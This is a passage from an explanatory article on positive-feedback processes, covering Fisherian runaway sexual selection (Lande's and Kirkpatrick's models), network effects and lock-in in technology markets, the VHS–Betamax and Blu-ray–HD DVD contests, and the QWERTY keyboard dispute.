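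Ord's example of super-exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on, shows why the difference matters. If the gains arrive once a month, the quantity grows about 310-fold in the first year. Its doubling time falls from 7.3 months at first to 1 month in the tenth month and half a month in the thirtieth, and keeps falling towards zero. But each round still takes a month, so the Zeno condition fails and the quantity is finite at every date.

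A falling doubling time therefore doesn't always mean that a quantity will reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose a quantity grows 2-fold in one month, 4-fold in the next and 16-fold in the third, with the growth factor squared each month. Its doubling time is 1 month in the first month, half a month in the second and a quarter of a month in the third, but the quantity is still finite at the end of every month. In Solomonoff's example, the doubling times can be added to find when the quantity reaches infinity, because each is the length of one doubling and the next doubling follows straight after it. Adding them here would wrongly give infinity after two months, because the sum would count only one doubling per month, when the second month contains two and the third contains four.

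## How can mate choice drive a trait to extremes?

In the evolution of animal ornaments, each round of feedback takes one generation, and the quantity that grows is the average size of a trait. The usual example is the peacock's tail, which takes energy to grow and lift and makes the bird easier for predators to see, so selection for survival should have kept it short. Darwin wrote in an 1860 letter, quoted in Memorial University's *Runaway Sexual Selection*, that the sight of a peacock's feather made him sick. He had already suggested in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that such traits spread because females prefer males that have them, and he developed the idea at length in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He used the term sexual selection for both this process and fights between males over mates.

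Darwin's proposal left the females' preference unexplained. In many species the male gives his young nothing but his genes, so a female who insists on a long-tailed mate seems to gain nothing by it. Lande and Arnold (1985) credit the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher with explaining the preference. Fisher published the idea in 1915 and developed it in his 1930 book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*.

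### Fisher's argument

Suppose that the males of a bird species differ in tail length, that some females prefer longer tails and others don't, and that both differences are partly genetic. Every bird carries genes for both traits, but only males grow the tail and only females choose mates. The reason for the preference doesn't matter. It might be a by-product of eyesight that evolved for finding food.

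Long-tailed males then mate more often, so genes for long tails become more common. The females with the strongest preference tend to mate with the males with the longest tails, and their young inherit both sets of genes. The sons grow long tails and the daughters prefer them. A bird with genes for a long tail therefore becomes more likely than average to carry genes for the preference, so the success of long-tailed males spreads the preference too. A stronger preference gives long tails a bigger advantage, which spreads both sets of genes further.

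The association forms even if the genes are on different chromosomes. Suppose half of all birds carry an ornament gene and half carry a preference gene, with no association between the two at first. Females with the preference gene accept only ornamented males, while other females mate at random. Each chick is equally likely to get its copy of each gene from its mother or its father. If the ornament does no harm, 62.5 per cent of the chicks carry the ornament gene. Of these, 55 per cent also carry the preference gene, compared with 42 per cent of the other chicks.

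When these chicks grow up and mate by the same rules, the preference gene rises from 50 to 51.25 per cent, even though choosy females have no more chicks than the others. The gene becomes more common because ornamented males, who do most of the mating, carry it more often than other males do.

Fisher also wrote that the "speed of development will be proportional to the development already attained", and concluded that the ornament would grow exponentially. In the growth equation, this is the case p = 1, where the percentage growth rate is constant.

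### Lande's model

Fisher gave no mathematical proof, and biologists were sceptical for decades. Kuijper, Pen and Weissing (2012), in *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory*, write that opinion changed with two models, by Russell Lande (1981) and Mark Kirkpatrick (1982). Lande treated the ornament and the preference as traits that many genes affect, so both can vary continuously, as height does in people.

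Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, give his two basic equations. From one generation to the next, the average ornament z and the average preference y change by

Δz = ½·G·β

Δy = ½·B·β

The symbols on the right are:

- β is the force of selection on the ornament. It is positive when males with larger ornaments leave more offspring.
- G is the genetic variance of the ornament, a measure of how much males differ in the genes that affect it.
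- B is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference, a measure of how strongly genes for large ornaments and genes for preferring them occur together.
- The factor ½ is there because selection acts only on males, who are half of the parents.

The equation for y contains no selection on the preference itself. Females leave the same number of young whatever they prefer, so the preference changes only because it is genetically linked to the ornament.

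The force β has two parts, since females favour longer tails and survival favours shorter ones. Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021), in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, restate Lande's results for the case in which females judge a male's tail relative to the average. Their results correspond to

β = b·y − c·(z − θ)

Here y is how much longer than average the typical female likes a tail to be, θ is the best length for survival, b is the strength of sexual selection and c is the strength of selection for survival. The two parts cancel when z = θ + (b/c)·y. This equation describes a line of possible equilibria, because a stronger preference can balance the survival disadvantage of a longer tail.

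Whether a population moves towards the line or away from it depends on how β itself changes. Over one generation, the females' part grows by b·½Bβ and the survival part grows by c·½Gβ. The force in the next generation is therefore

[1 + ½·(b·B − c·G)]·β

If the number in square brackets is below 1, each generation's change is smaller than the last and the population settles on the line. If it is above 1, each change is larger than the last and the population runs away. The number plays the role of the loop gain, g. It exceeds 1 when

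B/G > c/b

The left side is how much preference the population gains for each extra centimetre of tail. The right side is how much more preference is needed to support that centimetre. In a runaway, each increase in tail length adds more than enough preference to support it.

### A worked example

Suppose a bird's tail is the best length for survival, but the average female prefers a tail 1 centimetre longer. Let G = 1, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, so the threshold for B/G is 0.5. The force of selection starts at 0.2, and the average tail grows by 0.1 centimetres in the first generation. The loop gain is 0.98 if B = 0.3 and 1.02 if B = 0.7.

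| Generations | Extra tail length at B = 0.3 | Extra tail length at B = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 cm | 1.1 cm |
| 50 | 3.2 cm | 8.5 cm |
| 100 | 4.3 cm | 31 cm |
| 200 | 4.9 cm | 257 cm |

At B = 0.3, each generation adds 2 per cent less than the one before. These additions sum to 0.1/(1 − 0.98), or 5 centimetres, by the same formula as for the fading echo in a public address system. The preference rises from 1 to 2.5 centimetres. The population then stops changing, and its males survive less well than they could.

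At B = 0.7, each generation's gain is 2 per cent larger than the last, so in a species that breeds once a year the gain doubles about every 35 years. Fisher predicted this geometric growth. After ten generations, a biologist would have trouble telling the two populations apart.

The percentage stays at 2 because Lande held G and B constant. Kuijper and colleagues note that selection can change both, and that mating by choosy females can increase B. If stronger preferences raised B as the ornament grew, the percentage would rise too, and growth would be faster than exponential for a while. That couldn't last, because the genetic variation in the two traits limits their covariance, B.

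A runaway can also make a trait smaller. If tails start out longer than the females' preference can support, β is negative, and both the tail and the preference shrink faster and faster.

### A stable population can still have extreme ornaments

Raising B in the example from 0.3 to 0.45 keeps the population below the threshold, but the loop gain rises to 0.995 and the tail ends up 20 centimetres too long instead of 5. An extravagant ornament therefore does not prove that a runaway took place. How exaggerated the trait becomes also depends on where the population starts. If the females initially want tails 2 centimetres longer instead of 1, every increase in the example doubles.

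Two populations that live in identical surroundings can thus end up with very different males. Chance adds to the difference, because nothing in the basic model holds a population at any one point on the line. In simulations that Kuijper and colleagues describe, a population quickly reached the line and then drifted along it. This interests biologists who study how species form, because birds that no longer find each other's ornaments attractive may stop interbreeding. Mead and Arnold report a dispute over whether such drift is efficient enough to produce that result.

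The threshold depends on how females judge males. In the example, they compare males with the average, so their standard rises as tails get longer. If each female has a fixed favourite length, longer tails bring males closer to it, which weakens sexual selection. The condition then becomes B/G > 1 + c/b, and the threshold in the example rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

A threshold above 1 is hard to reach. The covariance B equals the genetic correlation between the two traits multiplied by the square root of the product of their genetic variances. With a correlation of 0.5, the genetic variance in female preference would have to be nine times that in male tails. *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected* (Hall, Kirkpatrick and West, 2000) likewise reports that a runaway with fixed favourites requires very large differences between females. It finds runaways most likely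 when preferences are open-ended, so that a bigger ornament is always more attractive.

Most biologists who work with these models think the stable case is more common. CSHL Press's *Evolution of Female Preferences*, a supplement to an evolution textbook, says the genetic correlation is more likely to be weak than strong. Mead and Arnold also consider a runaway less likely, because it requires more extreme genetic values. But they found that both outcomes were possible in all of the roughly 20 models that followed Lande's, including those in which the ornament is a sign of health.

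### Kirkpatrick's model

Kirkpatrick's model has just two genes, like the population described earlier. One gene gives males an ornament that makes them more likely to die, and the other makes females prefer ornamented males. If t is the share of birds with the ornament gene and p_f the share with the preference gene, Kuijper and colleagues give the changes per generation as

Δt = ½·t·(1 − t)·A

Δp_f = ½·D·A

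A is the net effect of selection on the ornament, which is the gain from extra matings minus the loss from deaths. D measures how much more often the two genes occur together than they would by chance. These are Lande's equations in another form, with t·(1 − t) in place of G and D in place of B. When D is zero, the preference doesn't change.

Suppose choosy females accept only ornamented males, and the ornament kills half of its bearers before they can mate. The extra matings exactly make up for the deaths when the share of females that are choosy is half the share of males born with the ornament gene. These balance points again form a line of equilibria. For example, the gene is in balance when 10 per cent of females are choosy and 20 per cent of males are born with it, or when the shares are 40 and 80 per cent. If more than half of the females are choosy, no balance exists and the gene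 spreads to every male, even though it kills half of them.

A trait can't run away in this model, because a male either has the ornament or doesn't, and a gene can't spread to more than 100 per cent of a population. But the two models agree despite their very different genetics, which makes it less likely that Fisher's mechanism depends on a convenient assumption about inheritance.

### The cost of choosing

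Both models assume that a female loses nothing by choosing among males. In *Limits to runaway sexual selection*, De Jong and Sabelis (1991) single out this assumption in Lande's work. A female who inspects many males uses time and energy, exposes herself to predators, and may end up without a mate.

Even a small cost of choosing changes where the population ends up. When a population is on Lande's line, β is zero, so the preference gains nothing from its link to the ornament, and any cost weakens the preference. A weaker preference can't support such long tails, so they shorten, and the population moves down the line until neither the preference nor the ornament is exaggerated. Kuijper and colleagues conclude that the slightest cost of choosing eliminates the line of equilibria.

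The slide can be slow, however. Suppose that in the example with B = 0.3, selection against choosiness weakens the average preference by 0.1 per cent each generation. The tail first grows much as before, then shrinks back towards its best length for survival, losing half its excess length about every 250 generations. A biologist studying the species during that time would find an exaggerated ornament, even though under the model it would not last in the long run.

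Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee found in 1991 that preferences can also last despite harming females' survival or fertility, if mutations tend to make the ornament smaller. This is plausible for a complicated structure such as a peacock's tail, because a random change is more likely to spoil it than to improve it. Mutation then keeps producing males with poor tails, so the sons of choosy females keep their advantage.

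If mutation shortens the average tail by u each generation, the tail holds steady only if selection lengthens it by u, so ½·G·β = u. The same selection strengthens the preference by ½·B·β, which equals u·B/G. If u is 0.01 centimetres and B/G is 0.3, the preference gains 0.003 centimetres a generation. If the preference carries a disadvantage of 0.1 per cent, it settles at 3 centimetres, where gain and loss are equal, and the tail settles 5.8 centimetres above its best length for survival. Doubling the disadvantage roughly halves both values.

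Day found a similar effect in 2000 with migration instead of mutation. In his model, males with smaller ornaments keep arriving from places where survival favours them, so females that prefer larger ornaments continue to benefit from having attractive sons.

A strong enough genetic link can overcome selection against the preference, even without mutation or migration. With B = 0.7 in the example, a population that starts near the best tail length for survival still moves away from it if this selection weakens the preference by less than about 2 per cent a generation. Hall and colleagues likewise found that runaways can still occur when selection acts directly on preferences.

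### Testing the genetic link

If Fisher's argument is right, a breeder who changes an ornament by choosing which males reproduce should also change the females' preferences, even without selecting among the females.

Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo tested this in 1994 with stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks. For 13 generations they bred some lines from the males with the longest stalks for their body size and other lines from the males with the shortest. When given a choice of males, females from the long-stalked lines and from unselected lines preferred long stalks, but females from the short-stalked lines preferred short ones. Anne Houde did a similar experiment on guppies that year, selecting males for more or less orange colouring. She also found that female preferences shifted in the same direction as the males' colouring.

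Another method is to compare families. In 1993, Theo Bakker found that stickleback families with redder sons had daughters with a stronger preference for red. Mead and Arnold list further work on the genetic link in crickets and fruit flies.

These experiments can also measure how strong the link is. When selection acts only on males, Lande's equations imply that the change in preference divided by the change in the ornament equals B/G. If selection lengthens tails by 2 centimetres and the tail length females prefer rises by 0.6 centimetres, B/G is 0.3. To know whether a population is above the runaway threshold, a biologist also needs c/b, which requires measuring how the ornament affects survival and mating in the wild. A positive result therefore confirms the link in Fisher's argument but does not show that the ornament ran away.

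The link also seems to be weaker than the early experiments suggested. A 2014 meta-analysis by Michael Greenfield and colleagues found that genetic correlations between trait and preference were uncommon and weak overall. This is a problem for any explanation in which females benefit only through attractive sons. It is less of a problem for the stable version of Fisher's process, which can work with a small B, than for a runaway, which needs a large one.

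The link is likely to be weak, partly because reproduction keeps breaking it up. Parents pass on their genes in new combinations, and under random mating the association between genes on different chromosomes halves every generation. It lasts only while choosy females keep renewing it. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* simulated mating and let the genetic values emerge from it instead of fixing them in advance. The study put these values into Lande's formula for every generation from 100 to 10,000. Under one of the preference rules, the formula did not predict a runaway in any simulation.

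Moore and colleagues argue that runaways may be easier to start when males fight over females. In their model, larger males have larger signals, such as horns, and a male becomes less aggressive when his opponent's signal is bigger than his own. As the signals grow, so do the males' bodies, which makes facing a large opponent more dangerous. A signal large enough to discourage a fight then becomes more of an advantage.

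The condition for a runaway has the same form as Lande's, with body size in place of female preference. In one example, the population settles when the covariance between signal and body size is 0.4 and runs away when it is 0.8, with everything else the same. Here the same genes can affect both the horns and the body, so shuffling genes does not break the link between the two traits. Biologists often observe large correlations between weapons and body size, but they have seldom measured how an opponent's traits affect a male's success, which the model also requires.

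### Do ornaments show a male's quality?

Many biologists explain extravagant ornaments differently. Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that an ornament can advertise a male's quality because it is a burden. If only a healthy male can survive with a huge tail, a female who chooses such a male gets healthier genes for her sons and daughters. The peahen's preference is useful in this explanation, called the good genes theory, whereas Fisher's theory doesn't require the ornament to show anything about the male except that females like it.

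A female may also benefit directly from her choice. If she picks a male who advertises that he is a good father, he may help her raise more young. Kuijper and colleagues consider such direct benefits the easiest explanation for a preference. But a male's parental ability and genetic quality need not be correlated, and a very attractive father may have to divide his care among many broods.

Mead and Arnold object to presenting Fisher's process and good genes as alternatives. If females choose mates by an ornament, and both the preference and the ornament are heritable, the two become genetically linked whether or not the ornament also indicates health. They think the useful question is how much good genes add. They find it plausible that the effect is small, because it depends on two correlations, one between the preference and the ornament and one between the ornament and overall fitness.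 If each is 0.3, for example, the correlation between the preference and fitness is only about 0.09.

The question was still open when Mead and Arnold wrote. David Houle and Alexey Kondrashov had argued that animals could evolve preferences specific enough to avoid most of the disadvantages of choosing, in which case even a weak genetic benefit could matter. Mead and Arnold said the most practical way to decide was to measure direct selection on preferences, a subject they described as almost unexplored.

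The ornithologist Richard Prum proposed in 2010 that biologists treat the process in Lande's and Kirkpatrick's models as their null model, the explanation they accept until they have evidence for something more. He chose it because it needs only heritable variation in an ornament and in the preference for it, while a good genes explanation also needs a dependable connection between the ornament and the male's quality. Prum therefore put the burden of proof on those who claim that an ornament carries information.

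This is a sensible rule against assuming that every ornament carries information about its bearer. But it favors Fisher's process more than theory fully supports. If being choosy reduces an animal's own survival or reproduction, the basic model predicts that exaggerated ornaments eventually disappear. A biologist who relies on the model therefore also has to show that choosiness does almost no such harm, or that something such as mutation maintains the preference. Finding no link between tail length and health is weak evidence for Fisher's explanation and no evidence that a runaway occurred.

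Species with several ornaments may offer a better test. In one group of models that Mead and Arnold review, the evolution of one ornament that indicates quality can block the evolution of others, presumably because a female gains little from checking a second sign of the same thing when checking takes effort. Fisher's process can easily produce several ornaments at once, even when selection acts directly on preferences. Mead and Arnold infer that the many ornaments of birds that display in groups, such as some grouse, are probably not all signs of quality.

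### What stops the process

Fisher saw that a runaway must end, and he named two ways the ornament itself could end it. The ornament can become so dangerous that lower survival cancels out the extra matings. It can also kill so many males that the survivors are scarce compared with the females. A male with a modest tail then finds mates easily, and an attractive one gains little from being preferred.

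Lande's model has no such stopping point above the threshold because sexual selection and selection for survival both grow in proportion to the ornament, so whichever is stronger at the start stays stronger. If selection for survival grows more steeply, it eventually catches up. Suppose we add to the runaway example a force against long tails that grows with the cube of their extra length. When the tail is 1 centimetre too long, the added force is only a thousandth as strong as the model's existing selection for survival. It still stops the runaway at about 22 centimetres. If the added force is ten times weaker, the runaway stops at about 65 centimetres.

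The process can also run short of genetic variation. Selection can act only on differences between males, and it tends to reduce them as the most successful versions of each gene spread. If G and B both fall by half, their ratio and the threshold stay the same, but the population responds half as strongly. In the runaway example, the gain per generation would then grow by 1 per cent instead of 2, and would take about 70 generations to double instead of 35. If all males were genetically alike, even very choosy females would not change the next generation. New mutations replace some of the lost variation. Mead and Arnold report that several features of genetic variation are notably stable in studies of real populations, though they knew of no such studies of ornaments and preferences.

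Selection against choosiness can reverse a runaway. In the example with B = 0.7, suppose this selection weakens the preference by 1 per cent a generation. The tail and the preference grow together at first, until the selection holds back the preference while the tail is still getting longer. Males with shorter tails then do better. Because of the genetic link, their success spreads weaker preferences, which give shorter tails a further advantage. The loop that lengthened the tail now shortens it until it is shorter than the best length for survival. In this simple version, a full swing takes about 290 generations, and each swing is larger than the last.

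More realistic costs can limit the size of the swings, so that the ornament grows and shrinks indefinitely. In *Runaway ornament diversity caused by Fisherian sexual selection*, Pomiankowski and Iwasa modelled several preferences evolving together. They found that preferences settle if the benefits of choice are large enough compared with its cost, and otherwise cycle. Small differences between populations, such as in the number of predators, are enough to put the cycles out of step and make the populations diverge quickly. Mead and Arnold suggest testing this by following natural or experimental populations over many generations to see whether their ornaments grow and shrink.

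## Why does one technical standard often take the whole market?

Many products become more useful when other people use them too, which economists call a network effect. If the effect is strong enough, a popular product attracts more users, which makes it more attractive to the next buyer. This feedback can be much faster than that of mate choice, which works through genes and takes generations.

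*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several ways a product can become more useful as more people own it. A telephone is directly more useful when there are more people to call. A computer becomes more useful indirectly, because programmers write more software for a machine that many people own. A common model of car is easier to repair because more garages have the parts and know how to fit them.

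A product's network includes the users of all compatible products. An ordinary stereo record plays on any make of stereo, so all stereo owners belong to one network. Quadraphonic records, which had four channels of sound, played only on machines with the same quadraphonic technology, so each technology had to attract its own network of users.

### Expectations can decide the winner

People who buy a machine today care how many others will use it over the next few years, but they can only guess the number. Katz and Shapiro modeled buyers who guess each network's size before they choose, and looked for outcomes in which the guesses turn out to be right.

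Suppose two firms sell incompatible products that cost nothing to make. The most eager customer would pay $10 for a product nobody else used, and each $1 cut in price attracts another 1,000 customers. A network of 8,000 users adds $14 to what each user will pay, and a network of 15,000 adds $20.

If customers expect the two firms to have equal networks, each firm sells 8,000 units at $8. If they expect the first firm to have all the users, the first firm sells 15,000 units at $15. The second firm could then attract customers only by paying them at least $5 each to take its product, so it sells nothing. Both expectations come true, and so would the expectation that the second firm would get all the users.

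Katz and Shapiro prove that an equal split of the market is always possible in their model, however strong the network effect. One firm can take the whole market only if the network effect is strong enough. In the example, a network of 10,000 users would have to add at least $10 to what each user is willing to pay.

The equal split may not last, however. The model covers only one period, but suppose customers expect each network to stay the size it was last year. Suppose also that, at around 8,000 users, another thousand would be worth $1.12 to each user. One firm's lead of 100 users would then grow to 112 the next year and about 125 the year after, a loop gain of 1.12. A firm has to cut its price by $1 to sell another thousand units, so the lead would shrink if another thousand users were worth less than $1 to each user.

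The firms could avoid the contest by making their products compatible. If a combined network of about 22,600 users adds $24 to a product's value, each firm sells about 11,300 units at about $11.30. Two firms that had been sharing the market would each double their revenue, from $64,000 to about $128,000. But the revenue of a firm that had the market to itself would fall from $225,000 to about $128,000. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society.

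### Buyers who choose one after another

The economist Brian Arthur asked how one product might get ahead in the first place. He set out his answer in a 1983 working paper at IIASA, an applied research institute in Austria. According to IIASA, the work took six years and 14 rewrites to get published. It appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

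Arthur's model has two types of buyer, who arrive one at a time in random order. One type prefers product A and the other product B, but both also value a product more if it already has more users. Suppose the preference is worth 9.5 units and each existing user adds 1 unit. As long as neither product leads by 10 users, all buyers follow their own taste, so the lead changes like a running count of heads minus tails.

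Once a product leads by 10 users, even buyers who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it, so every later buyer adds to the lead. This is lock-in, and in the example it happens after an average of 100 buyers. Before then, nothing pushes the leader further ahead, so an observer would see no sign of a runaway. The order in which the first buyers happen to arrive decides which product wins.

Lock-in also becomes harder to reverse as the lead grows. A buyer who prefers B will choose it with a subsidy of slightly more than half a unit when A leads by 10 users, but needs more than 90 units when A leads by 100.

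The winner may also be the worse product for everyone. Suppose A is worth 10 units plus 0.1 for each existing user, while B is worth 5 units plus 0.3 for each existing user. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later buyer also chooses A because it is the better choice at the time. With 1,000 existing users, A is worth 110 units, but B would have been worth 305 with the same number.

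### The urn model

Arthur's buyers choose predictably, based on their own tastes and the number of users each product has. Another model, which mathematicians describe with balls and urns or bins, leaves some chance in every choice. Each new buyer picks a product with a probability proportional to its number of users raised to a power p. The table shows the leader's chance of getting the next buyer.

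| Current shares | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 per cent | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 80 and 20 per cent | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 90 and 10 per cent | 75% | 90% | 99% |

At p = 0.5, the leader's share of new buyers is smaller than its share of existing users, so its lead tends to shrink. At p = 2, its share of new buyers is larger, so its lead tends to grow. At p = 1, its expected share stays the same.

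In the long run, if p is below 1, the two products end up with equal shares. If p is exactly 1, the shares settle at a level nobody can predict. When each product starts with one user, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If p is above 1, one product eventually gets every new buyer. Oliveira (2005), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, credits this last result to a paper by Khanin and Khanin on the growth of nerve cells.

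### Why one product wins above p = 1

The proof uses a construction that Burgess Davis published in 1990 and attributed to Herman Rubin. It replaces the contest between the products with two separate clocks.

When a product has n users, its clock waits a random time, averaging 1/n^p, before adding the next user. The waiting times are exponential, which means that the chance of a new user in the next instant doesn't depend on how long the clock has already waited. If the products have n and m users, the chance that the first product gets the next one is

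n^p/(n^p + m^p)

The urn model uses this same rule, so the arrivals from both clocks, listed in order of time, form a sequence of choices with the same probabilities as in the urn.

Now consider one clock alone. Starting from one user, the average time it takes to add infinitely many is

1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + 1/4^p + …

The sum is finite if p is above 1. At p = 2, for example, it is about 1.64. At p = 1 it grows without limit, as it did for round times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The threshold is the same because each clock roughly follows the growth equation dA/dt = A^p.

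So if p is above 1, both products would reach infinitely many users in a finite time, and the chance that they do so at exactly the same moment is zero. Suppose the first gets there at time 1.3 and the second would get there at time 1.9. At time 1.3 the second still has a finite number of users, perhaps five. Infinitely many buyers have already chosen by then, and they make up the entire history of the urn. The second product's sixth user would arrive only after that, so the product stays at five forever.

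The clocks are only a way to work out the order of choices. In the market, buyers might arrive once a minute or once a month, and the number of users is always finite.

### Small leads and large ones

With p = 2, a product that has 4 users against a rival's 6 still wins about one time in eight. With 40 users against 60, it has the same share but wins less than one time in a thousand, because luck is much less likely to overturn a lead of twenty users than a lead of two.

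Oliveira proves a more general version of this for markets with a power p above 1. If a product has 52 per cent of a very large number of users, it is extremely unlikely ever to fall to 51 per cent. But a clear leader can take a long time to emerge. The probability that the losing product gets more than n users falls roughly in proportion to n^(1−p). At p = 2, the loser is a tenth as likely to pass ten million users as to pass one million, but at p = 1.1 it is still about 80 per cent as likely.

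A power slightly above 1 therefore guarantees a single winner only if buyers keep arriving forever. In a real market, buyers may run out or move on to a new technology while both products still have many users.

### VHS against Betamax

Sony introduced its Betamax home video recorder in 1975. The Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed in 1976 with VHS, whose cassettes did not fit Betamax machines. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) gives the annual production of both formats.

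| Year | Beta machines (thousands) | VHS machines (thousands) | VHS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 39% |
| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 44% |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 60% |
| 1979 | 851 | 1,336 | 61% |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 66% |
| 1981 | 3,020 | 6,478 | 68% |
| 1982 | 3,717 | 9,417 | 72% |
| 1983 | 4,572 | 13,645 | 75% |
| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 80% |
| 1985 | 3,387 | 40,977 | 92% |
| 1986 | 1,106 | 29,553 | 96% |
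| 1987 | 669 | 39,767 | 98% |
| 1988 | 148 | 44,761 | 99.7% |

Sony's Beta format lost market share every year from 1976, but its production rose until 1984 and then collapsed. Before the collapse, anyone who looked only at Beta's production would have seen it grow more than tenfold in six years.

The feedback can't explain how VHS got ahead, because at the end of 1977 Beta still had the larger total, about 619,000 machines to VHS's 449,000. Cusumano and colleagues argue that deliberate decisions gave VHS its lead. Sony prepared its factory before asking other firms to adopt its design, refused to license Hitachi in 1975, and did not want to make machines for other companies to sell under their own names. JVC supplied such machines and let its partners help improve the format. By the end of 1976 it had the support of Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi and its parent company, Matsushita.

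Playing time mattered too. The first Betamax recorded for one hour, and the American electronics company RCA had concluded from a trial with customers that a recorder needed at least two. In 1977 RCA asked Matsushita for a machine that could record a football game. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and in two months doubled the VHS playing time to four hours. RCA then sold Matsushita's machines, and several other American brands followed it to VHS. By 1978 the VHS group could make 126,000 machines a month, almost twice as many as the Beta group.

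Films on tape later strengthened the feedback. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of American video recorder owners bought no recorded tapes, so it mattered little to them which format their neighbours had. Rentals and sales of recorded tapes grew quickly in the 1980s. Shops stocked more VHS tapes because more customers had VHS machines, and the wider selection led new customers to buy VHS machines too.

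The production figures allow a rough estimate of how strong the feedback was. In the urn model, the ratio of new VHS machines to new Beta machines should equal the ratio of existing machines raised to the power p. Using each format's total at the end of the previous year, p is between about 1.5 and 1.7 for 1981 to 1984, and about 2.4 for 1985. The rise in 1985 is consistent with recorded tapes becoming more important.

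But the calculation attributes all of VHS's advantage to its number of users. Some buyers chose VHS for its price or brand, and Zenith, a leading American maker of televisions, switched from Beta to VHS in 1984, so the feedback was probably weaker than calculated. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won in the long run even without recorded tapes, but that the tapes hastened Beta's end and kept it from surviving as a second format.

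### Blu-ray against HD DVD

The next major contest over a home video format ended much more suddenly. HD DVD, led by Toshiba, and Blu-ray, backed by Sony and others, were incompatible discs for high-definition films. Both went on sale in 2006, and film studios split between them. On 4 January 2008 Warner Bros., which had released films on both, said it would support only Blu-ray. Netflix, Best Buy and Walmart sided with Blu-ray in February, and on 19 February Toshiba announced it would give up HD DVD.

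The contest ended less than seven weeks after Warner's announcement because the other companies could act on what they expected customers to do, without waiting for Blu-ray to accumulate users. They knew from the announcement which disc would have more films. A few large companies also made most of the important choices, and a single studio could move a whole catalogue of films, whereas each buyer in the urn model adds only one user.

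After Blu-ray won the contest, many people kept buying ordinary DVDs, which Blu-ray players could also play, and later moved to streaming.

### Do inferior standards win?

IIASA's account of Arthur's work presents the QWERTY keyboard layout and VHS as inferior products that won. People have disputed for decades whether they were inferior.

The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example in 1985. Typists learned QWERTY because employers had QWERTY machines, and employers bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. In 1936, August Dvorak patented a layout that put the most common letters under the strongest fingers. David cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to it sped up enough to recover the cost of retraining within ten days. If those results were right, offices had kept a worse keyboard for half a century because everyone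 else used it.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that they had found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. A post in the Yarchive collection, apparently by one of the two, describes flaws in the Navy study. The two groups of typists were not comparable. The study also measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first day to the last, but measured the QWERTY group's gain from the average of the first four days to the average of the last four. If a typist improved steadily from 30 to 50 words a minute over 20 days, the first method would show a gain of 20 words a minute and the second about 17.

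In a more careful 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, Earle Strong retrained a group of QWERTY typists on the Dvorak keyboard. According to the encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. Strong then trained them further alongside equally able typists who continued with QWERTY, and the Dvorak group did no better.

Later research has not fully settled the matter. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that studies from the 1950s to the 1970s found little or no advantage for Dvorak. Critics have also accused Strong of bias, and he had only ten typists in each group. In 2013, however, the economist Ricard Torres concluded that Dvorak did have definite advantages. The evidence supports at most a modest advantage, much smaller than the Navy reported.

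A modest advantage may not be worth the trouble of switching. If Dvorak typists were 5 per cent faster, someone who types for two hours a day would need more than four years of working days to recover 100 hours of retraining. That person could sensibly stay with QWERTY even if keyboards had no network effect.

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis separated three claims. The first is that early events affected which product won, which may do no harm. The second is that people chose a product that turned out to be worse, though they could not have known it at the time. The third is that people knew of a better product, would have gained from switching even after paying the costs, and still failed to switch. Only the third shows that a market produced a worse result than it could have, and they thought convincing examples of it were very hard to find.

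VHS is a poor example of the third claim. Cusumano and colleagues report that Beta may have had a better picture, but that neither format kept more than a temporary advantage in features, price or picture quality. For most of the early years, VHS also offered longer recording times than Beta, which many buyers wanted.

Such failures may be rare partly because somebody can profit by preventing them. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can often deal with network effects. In the earlier example, B was worth less than A to the first buyer but much more to the thousandth. If one company owned B, it could pay the first 17 buyers a total of about 44 units to choose B, after which buyers would choose it without payment. The company could recover this money many times over from later customers.

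This solution quickly gets more expensive as A gains users. The owner of B would need to pay about 380 units if A already had 100 users, and about 18,400 if A had 1,000. It also requires an owner who can collect the later gains, and investors who know in advance that B will be better.

Farrell and Saloner (1985) concluded in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* that firms in an industry can't get stuck with an inferior standard if they all want the same thing and know it, because the first firm to switch can count on the others to follow. If each firm is unsure what the others want, they may all wait, even though they would all prefer to switch. They can reduce the problem by talking to each other.

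Railways show that coordination can work on a large scale. *Path Dependence*, an article in an encyclopedia of economic history, uses track gauge, the distance between the rails, as an example of a network effect, because a gauge is more valuable to a railway when connecting lines use the same one. In 1886, railway companies in the southern United States agreed to change their gauge to fit the northern network, and moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. Arthur's model shows that a market can lock in an inferior standard, but not how often this happens. Neither the keyboard nor VHS is good evidence that it happens often.

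### When markets do not tip

Economists say a market tips when a small lead turns into dominance. Farrell and Klemperer write in a survey of network effects and switching costs that new firms then find it hard to enter the market. But network effects don't always lead to tipping.

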